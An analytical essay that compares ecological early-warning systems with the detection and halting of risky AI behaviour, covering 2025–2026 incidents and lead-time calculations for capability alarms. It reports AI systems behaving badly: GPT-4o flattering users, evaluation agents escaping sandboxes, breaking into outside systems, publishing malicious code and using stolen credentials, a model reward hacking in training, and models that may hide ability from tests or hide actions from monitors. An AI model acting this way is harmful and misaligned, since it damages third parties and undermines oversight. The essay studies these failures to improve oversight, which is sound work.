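In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, monitored its use over the weekend, and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they did not want to destabilise the service.

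The 2026 incidents involve agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. From 11 to 13 July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face's staff had already detected and stopped the intrusion when the two companies made contact. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff began stopping the test runs that day. They traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July and announced it on 21 July.

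The announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. It found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests that the company believed were sealed off from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review and halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

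| Case | Start | Noticed | Action | Time to notice | Time from notice to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | Restored the old version, 28–29 April | 3 days | 1 to 2 days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April 2026 | 23 July | Stopped cyber tests, 23 July | About 3 months | Same day |
| OpenAI agents' access to a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | Told the government, 10 September | 6 to 11 weeks | 10 to 40 days |
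| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 19 July | Began stopping tests, 19 July | 8 days | Same day |
| OpenAI training incident | 20 September 2026 | 20 September | Paused training, 20 September | Same day | Same day |

In the row for Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, the last column shows how long OpenAI took to tell the government, which was longer than any of the shutdowns took.

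In September a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, and the company paused work on its most capable models. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and the company's internal use of the models.

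On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers while testing an OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

### Early signs that did not lead to a stop

OpenAI took eight days to notice the Hugging Face attack, but warning signs had appeared well before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May. In late May, an internal team saw signs of this access and saw agents leaving messages for one another, which the test set-up did not allow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused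 an internal service to fail. The security team opened an incident the next day, repaired the service and let the tests resume. Agents had internet access again by 8 July, the day OpenAI says the repair was completed.

If detection ends when the people responsible accept that the alarm is real, OpenAI's took about seven weeks, from late May to 19 July. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know what the team in May had seen. OpenAI now says some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Inshore cod fishers similarly noticed the decline years before the scientists' estimates changed.

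The GPT-4o update also had an early sign, when some expert testers told OpenAI before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy. Its formal tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, so it went ahead. It later called the decision wrong and promised to let concerns like the testers' block a launch even when the measurements look good.

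Anthropic had no alarm because it reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, the written records of what a model did, and generally did so after the fact. When staff searched 141,006 test runs, they took two days to find breaches that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Unlike an ecologist waiting for a longer record, Anthropic already had the data and could have shortened the delay by reading it sooner.

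Both companies now rely on automated monitors. In Anthropic's review, only six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in. A monitor that caught all six and gave a false alarm in one of every thousand safe runs would raise 141 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be right. Most of the lake alarms were also false because the events they warned of were rare.

A false alarm about an AI system does much less damage than one about an ecosystem, provided that staff respond by stopping one run. Closing a fishery unnecessarily loses a season's income, whereas stopping one test run wastes some computing time. Anthropic's new monitor blocks the suspect action, ends the task and alerts a person. Staff still decide whether to stop everything else too, which would be more expensive.

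OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that should issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

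Under the rule, the required lead time is about an hour, because staff can switch off a run almost at once and only the delay before they do so counts. OpenAI says that its current monitors, had they been running on the July tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample time. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, so it has some of the hindsight that made the lake indicators look better.

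Like a harvest control rule, the 30-minute rule fixes the response before the alarm comes. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule can still fail if staff are too quick to dismiss a real alarm as false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this problem in a related process. Automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, which left the tasks in use for longer. OpenAI eventually aims to have severe cases trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

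Neither company had properly monitored the tests where the trouble started. OpenAI had been monitoring many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the July tests. Anthropic says its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Both companies had also switched off some safeguards in these tests to measure what the models could do.

### What a shutdown undoes and what it leaves

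Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so they can reverse a change inside it almost perfectly, which nobody can do with a lake. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint made before the behaviour appeared. OpenAI used the same kind of remedy on a finished product when it restored an older version of GPT-4o.

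OpenAI deactivated the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack, encrypted it and restricted access to it. The company could presumably restore it, so this step is also reversible, and its value depends on how well the company guards the files.

The effects outside the company are harder to undo. One of the Claude models published a malicious software package, which was online for about an hour. By the time the package registry removed it, 15 real systems had run the code, and the model had used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. On 30 July Anthropic had still not managed to reach one of the three organisations affected. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, where others could have copied it again. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its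 agents. Their response began when they heard, and they may have passwords to replace and systems to check long after the agents have stopped.

Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case, because no later action can undo it. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran only on computers under its control. If it had published the weights, users could have kept running the flawed version indefinitely. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute, a commentator rather than a researcher, said at the time that nobody can roll back an open-source model. The alarm therefore has to come before publication, just as it has to come before a lake turns turbid if the lake would stay that way even after all phosphorus input ended.

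Jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, spread in a similar way. Withdrawing a model after a jailbreak becomes known protects only that model. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that works broadly on its Fable 5 model, and it suspects that no developer can prevent this completely. Other models may also have the same abilities. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking skill its agents showed in July. A halt at one company may therefore gain only the time until another developer catches up.

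A model is harder to stop when people depend on it. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The rollback restored the earlier version but could not undo the advice that people had already received and perhaps followed. A shutdown also disrupts users who depend on the model. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, older Claude models remained available, which limited the disruption. If businesses build their daily work around one model and have no alternative, its developer will probably hesitate longer before switching it off.

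### How regulators reach a binding order

The withdrawal in June is the clearest case of a government stopping a model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Fable 5 was unavailable within hours.

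The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. Fable 5 had been on sale for only days, so the government must have noticed the supposed problem, decided on a response and issued the order within that time. None of the fishery closures described earlier was nearly as fast.

The government moved quickly, but its letter gave no specific reason, and officials told Anthropic about a jailbreak verbally. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt all new releases. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear technical grounds.

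*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order cartoonish. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, replied that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July. The Free Press Journal quotes Anthropic as saying that Commerce Department researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already adequate, the order was close to a false alarm that left users without the models for up to 19 days. But this account comes from Anthropic, and the researchers may have judged only whether the safeguards hold. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6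 model to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

In the European Union the route to an order has more steps. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act lays out this sequence:

1. The Commission learns of a problem from the developer's incident report, or from an alert by its panel of independent scientists (Article 90).
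2. It asks the developer for documents and sets a date for the reply (Article 91).
3. If the documents do not settle the matter, the Commission's AI Office consults a board of member states and tests the model (Article 92).
4. The Commission may open a dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, and can make those commitments binding (Article 93).
5. It asks the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
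6. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, after hearing its side (Article 101).

The Act sets no maximum length for any of these steps. If the Commission allowed two weeks for documents, a month for testing and two weeks for dialogue, it would ask for a withdrawal 58 days after learning of the problem, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. The Commission could move faster, because the Act does not require testing before a withdrawal request, but it would still have to show that the request was necessary and appropriate.

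Powers like these suit a lasting danger from a product on the market better than a sudden incident inside a company. The Act's duties concern models that a developer places on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether they cover an internal research model like the one that drove the July attack.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the 2026 incidents mention no Commission order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The only binding order against a model in these cases came from the US government, under export-control law rather than a law written for AI.

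Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter than the time a stop order takes, but they only require developers to tell the authorities what happened.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 |
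| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |

All these deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so they don't shorten the weeks or months that companies took to notice, which made up most of the delay in the table of cases. They could shorten the time between noticing an incident and reporting it. OpenAI told the government about the Medicare portal at least ten days after learning of the access, more than three times New York's limit, though that law had not taken effect and might not cover such a case. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks about an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a wiki site.

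How a law defines an incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. California's law defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, so a developer might argue that a break-in that injured nobody does not count. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor their most capable models for serious incidents during training and testing. This would shorten the time it takes to detect incidents, which reporting deadlines cannot do.

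### Whether companies will stop

Before these incidents came to light, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a new version had dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

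A developer can defend the change by arguing that pausing alone achieves little, because its competitors would continue and the most careful company would lose influence over how the technology develops. The objection is that the exception applies just when a pause matters most, because companies are most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind. Canada's 16% rule for cod failed in a similar way.

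Companies have nonetheless stopped work several times since then, mostly by choice.

| What stopped | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to Fable 5 | US government | 19 days (12 June to 1 July) |
| Anthropic's external cyber tests | Anthropic | At most 39 days (from 23 July, running again by 31 August) |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Anthropic | Several weeks |
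| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | OpenAI | Two weeks (announced 18 August) |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days (20 September to 1 October) |

The voluntary stops were real sacrifices. OpenAI says that its summer measures came at significant cost and delayed its research, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. In April it also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, though training could continue. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty and reinstated them only after repairing them. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed a smaller stop, in which the company paused internal access to a model built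 for long tasks after staff saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

None of these stops shows that a company would give up months of progress or let a rival overtake it. The longest lasted a few weeks, and most came after an incident, when doing nothing would have been hard to defend in public. OpenAI's August slowdown is a partial exception, because the company also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach a critical level of hacking ability.

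The two companies also disagreed about how much needed to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI slowing down in August while Anthropic said its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Both were preparing to go public, so each had a financial reason to keep releasing models. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused part of its own training for several weeks. This is compatible with its earlier statement because the pause covered only the riskier training tasks.

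In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, and wanted it adopted as soon as possible. Some of its senior leaders and many of its staff had signed a letter asking for more coordination. Anthropic later said it also supported coordination because monitoring gets harder as models improve. A joint pause would answer the argument behind the February revision, because no company would fall behind by stopping. But someone would have to check that every company had stopped, and such checks barely exist.

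OpenAI's September pause shows how little outsiders can check. The company decided when to start, what to cover and when to resume. It announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI risks, had meanwhile reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

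## How much warning AI indicators can give

After an alarm, AI developers can halt a test run within an hour and withdraw a model within a day or two. The monitors described in the previous section respond to what a model is doing, so they give hours of notice at best. To get longer notice, companies test what a model can do and set an alarm below the level of ability they consider dangerous. How many months of notice this gives depends on how far below that level the alarm is set, how fast models improve and how often the company tests them.

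### Alarm levels in the companies' frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of these policies describe dangerous levels of ability and compare test results with them. Such a level is like the threshold at which a lake collapses, except that a company chooses it by judgement.

Google's approach comes closest to a warning system in the ecologists' sense. Google DeepMind (2024), the company's AI laboratory, planned to test its models often enough to get warning before one reached a Critical Capability Level, at which it could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets an alert threshold for each of these levels. The alert should go off if a model may reach the level before the next full assessment, so the safety margin depends on the time between assessments.

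The framework gives no figure for the margin, which Google calls its safety buffer, and sets no fixed interval between tests. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It checks later versions after post-training, which refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. After an alert, staff judge how close the model is to the danger level and draw up a response. If they find that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may be to move the threshold.

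An alert does not necessarily stop training either. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, if a model passed the alarm before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development or add other protections, such as more precise tests. The 2026 version requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, although Google must also judge that it protects the model's weights adequately.

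According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's earlier method included a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates of how further progress would affect test results, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the testing interval for post-training improvements from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams into frequent testing at the expense of better tests.

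Since rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

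OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, regardless of release plans. High therefore acts as an alarm for Critical. OpenAI noted in its April 2025 revision of the framework that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

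### Turning a margin into months

Suppose a model's ability doubles every T months, and let A be the alarm level and D the danger level. Ability t months after the alarm is A × 2^(t/T), which reaches D after

lead = T × log₂(D/A)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two levels. If the alarm is set at a quarter of the danger level, two doublings remain. A doubling time of 4 months gives 8 months of warning, and a doubling time of 89 days gives just under 6 months.

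*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, defines a model's time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon since 2024 at 89 days, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

A company gets the full lead time only if it notices immediately that a model has passed the alarm level. A model may pass that level the day after a test and go undetected until the next one, and the tests themselves take time. The table therefore subtracts the whole interval between tests and an assumed month of testing from the lead time, with the alarm set at a quarter of the danger level.

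| Doubling time | Lead from the margin alone | Left with tests every 3 months | Left with tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 5.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 89 days | 5.8 months | 1.8 months | Alarm 1.2 months too late |

These are worst cases. If the crossing falls at a random moment between tests, the company loses only half the interval on average, so the 1 month in the third row becomes 4. But a company that plans for the average will have less notice than it expected about half the time.

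An error in placing the danger level shortens the warning just as much. If models become dangerous at half the level the company assumed, one of the two doublings disappears. With a four-month doubling time and tests every three months, the notice drops from four months to zero. An error that large is easy to imagine, since Anthropic considers the evidence too weak to set a precise buffer.

The formula also gives the margin a company needs. For N months of usable notice, with an interval of I months and tests that last m months, the ratio of danger level to alarm level must be

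D/A = 2^((N + I + m)/T)

If tests run every six months, an alarm must be set at about a fifth of the danger level to give two months' notice when ability doubles every four months, and at about an eighth when it doubles every 89 days. If tests run every three months, it can be set at about a third and a quarter of the danger level, respectively.

Anthropic's policy illustrates normal progress with a ninefold increase a year in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. At that rate, Anthropic's old buffer represented about 10 months of progress if it was sixfold in effective compute. A company that tested at every fourfold increase, as Anthropic's 2024 policy prescribed, could have a factor of only 1.5, or about two months, left after the test that detected the crossing. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, that factor would last about one month.

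### Readings beyond the range of the tests

The calculation assumes that a company can measure its models' ability at any level, but the time horizon stopped giving clear readings in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly this happened. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

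She does not take the 12 hours literally, because METR's test suite contains few very long tasks and the human completion times for those are often guesses. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range. That is 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. The uncertainty about the model's level was therefore larger than the 8 months of warning from an alarm at a quarter of the danger level.

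In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Suppose the danger level were a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month. An alarm set at a quarter of that, 40 hours, would be in the range METR cannot measure reliably. An alarm at 16 hours would give a longer lead, about 13 months if the horizon doubled every four months or 10 months if it doubled every 89 days, but nobody could reliably check during that time whether progress was on schedule.

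METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly available models and concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Ecologists can get a clearer reading by waiting for a longer record, but METR has to write harder tasks and time people doing them, which takes at least a month for a task that takes an expert a month.

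OpenAI has proposed an indicator that would not run out of tasks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company wants to base shared capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout training, so tests could be only days apart. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare their values and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

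### From High to Critical in seven months

Hacking ability is where an AI developer's models have most clearly gone from an alarm level to a danger level. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, and it cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the newest models have exceeded even the faster trend. If a regulator sets an alarm at a quarter of the danger level, two doublings before it, the revised doubling time alone reduces the lead from 16 months to 9.4.

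OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model 208 days later, on 1 September. At the institute's doubling time of 4.7 months, that is about one and a half doublings, so the two levels were less than a factor of three apart if that rate applies to them. Few people had expected Critical so soon. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, remarked that the Critical level for hacking "sounds extremely high", and OpenAI reached it less than a year and a half later.

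The notice may well have been shorter than seven months. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might already have critical hacking ability and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. If Astra did have the ability by then, and the next 25 days were spent confirming it, OpenAI had six months between High and Critical, and the specific warning about Astra gave no lead time.

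OpenAI had given earlier warning in biology. It says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in that field, it announced how it was strengthening its safeguards. At that level, its framework requires safeguards only for release.

### A threshold that is hard to see in advance

Some alarms can give little warning because the danger level is itself a change in the speed of progress. Google defines one of its levels for AI research as the point when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than historical rates. A company can confirm this only after it has happened. Anthropic's version requires the company to observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress, with automated research plausibly explaining much of the increase. Anthropic measures the normal rate partly by the fastest progress over at least three generations of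 models. It revised the definition in July 2026 and acknowledged that the threshold has been hard to make measurable.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, normally rises by about 14 points a year. If progress doubled, the index would gain an extra 3.5 points in three months. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 162. Three months of doubled progress would therefore add less than the 4-point gap between these two models, and one unusually good release could look like acceleration.

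METR investigated Anthropic's progress from inside the company, and the blogger thezvi summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Cotra, who was not on the team, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

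About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its published assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. If 1.5 was the alarm level and 2 the danger level, the alarm gave at most six weeks' warning. But METR's interval contains both figures, so they may describe the same rate, in which case there was no warning.

Acceleration also shortens every other lead time. If the doubling time of a dangerous ability also halved, an 8-month lead would shrink to 4 months, or to between 2.7 and 6.2 months across METR's interval. Ashwin and colleagues found the same weakness in ecosystem forecasts, which fail when the trend in the driver changes.

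In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from records of real work. Between June and October, the length of OpenAI's internal research tasks that models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, whereas real work is messier.

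If he is right, an alarm based on benchmarks sounds early and leaves more time than the formula suggests. But his evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, with little or nothing from Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration. It also concerns research work, and the argument fits hacking poorly because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on real systems.

### Models that recognise tests

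An alarm also depends on the test showing what the model can do. A model that recognises a test could score low on purpose, or behave better during the test than in use. Anthropic's policy states that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". For systems that automate research, the policy recommends that developers consider whether their AI has manipulated the evidence about its own safety, because by then AI may be doing much of the risk assessment.

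METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check made before OpenAI released GPT-5. METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and judged it unlikely that the model was deliberately underperforming, though the review caught many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist designed to show whether the results could mislead, and expected the method to need considerable work as models improved.

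That check works only while a model's reasoning reveals its intentions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this property monitorability and describes testing for it during training and before deployment. The conditions for passing the first limit in OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would focus on monitorability, because the company finds that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

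The formula also gives the delay in the alarm when a model hides some of its ability. A model that shows half of what it can do delays the alarm by one doubling time, or four months at the slower of the two rates. A model that shows a quarter delays it by two doubling times, which uses up the whole margin of an alarm set at a quarter of the danger level. Nobody has shown that a model delayed a company's alarm in this way. Cheating that inflates a score makes the alarm come early.

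### Notice compared with the time to stop

No published study appears to have measured how far ahead an indicator warned of an abrupt change in an AI system's behaviour, the way Lindegren and colleagues did for the Baltic. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's replay of the July attack, in which its new monitors gave more than a day's notice of the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sealed test environment. In the live September incident, the system flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In both cases, the monitors warned of harm from behaviour that had already started.

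The table compares the notice from capability tests with the stopping times in the previous section. The alarm is again set at a quarter of the danger level, and the table uses the worst-case notice and the earlier estimate of 58 days for a European order.

| Response | Time it takes | 4-month doubling, tests every 3 months | 4-month doubling, tests every 6 months | 89-day doubling, tests every 3 months | 89-day doubling, tests every 6 months |
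|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a run | About an hour | In time | In time | In time | 1.2 months late |
| Withdrawing a model | 1 to 2 days | In time | In time | In time | 1.2 months late |
| European withdrawal request | 58 days | 2 months to spare | 1 month late | Just late | 3 months late |

An AI run can be halted so quickly that the halt will be late only if the problem is noticed late. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a control OpenAI has built into the systems that run its models, which cuts off further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Shortening that delay would save at most 35 seconds, whereas testing every three months instead of every six would save three months in the worst case.

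Withdrawing a model takes longer, but still far less time than any positive lead in the table, if the company has not published the weights. The US order against Anthropic's models in June belongs in the same row because the government acted within days of the release. Of the three, only the European procedure has a length comparable to the lead. It would also start later than the table assumes unless the company told the Commission about the alarm the day it sounded.

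Stopping is usually not enough, because a company that wants to resume has to build the safeguards it lacked, which takes longer than stopping. On 18 August, 11 days after it found that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI still had a significant number of tasks on hold while it moved them to more secure systems. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. For models that could automate AI research, Google recommends security well beyond its present baseline, and Anthropic's plans include research projects on protection against the most capable attackers. Neither company's policy gives a completion date for this work.

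A halt resembles a ban on angling in the simulated fishery, and the safeguards resemble the shoreline trees. A company that starts on the safeguards only when the alarm sounds needs the halt to last until they are ready, unless the warning comes early enough to finish them first. Google could face this problem, because it may decide on the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level.

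### Whether a smooth trend can be a regime shift

One objection to the comparison with lakes is that the abilities of AI models rise along fairly smooth curves, whereas a lake near its threshold can collapse with little visible change beforehand. In AI models, no stable state disappears and nothing has to recover from disturbances, so critical slowing down has no counterpart. On this view, a company can extend the curve to predict future abilities and does not need an indirect statistic.

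The objection is right that the variance of test scores can't be expected to warn of a dangerous model. But the formula for required lead time does not depend on critical slowing down. It requires only a rising quantity, a level at which harm becomes possible and a delay in the response, all of which apply to AI. A smooth curve even makes forecasting easier, as long as people know the danger level and the rate of increase stays steady.

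A smooth rise in ability can also lead to a sudden change in what a model does. Astra's general score was only four points above that of GPT-5.6 Sol, about what the normal trend would produce in three and a half months, yet it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. A model that can complete only nine of the ten steps in an attack does little damage, but a modest improvement in the tenth step makes the attack work. In its September post on safety cases, OpenAI cites the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason safety cases are hard to make rigorous.

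Automated research could break the steady trend. Suppose each doubling makes AI better at improving AI, so that the next takes 20% less time. Starting from four months, the first two doublings take 7.2 months, close to the 8 of a steady trend, and the next two take 4.6. Continued indefinitely, this pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into 20 months, but in practice something such as the supply of chips would slow the process. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, according to thezvi, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Lakes have a similar feedback, in which sediment releases phosphorus as the water gets richer in nutrients. A company that extended the early part of the curve in a straight line would make its largest error at the end.
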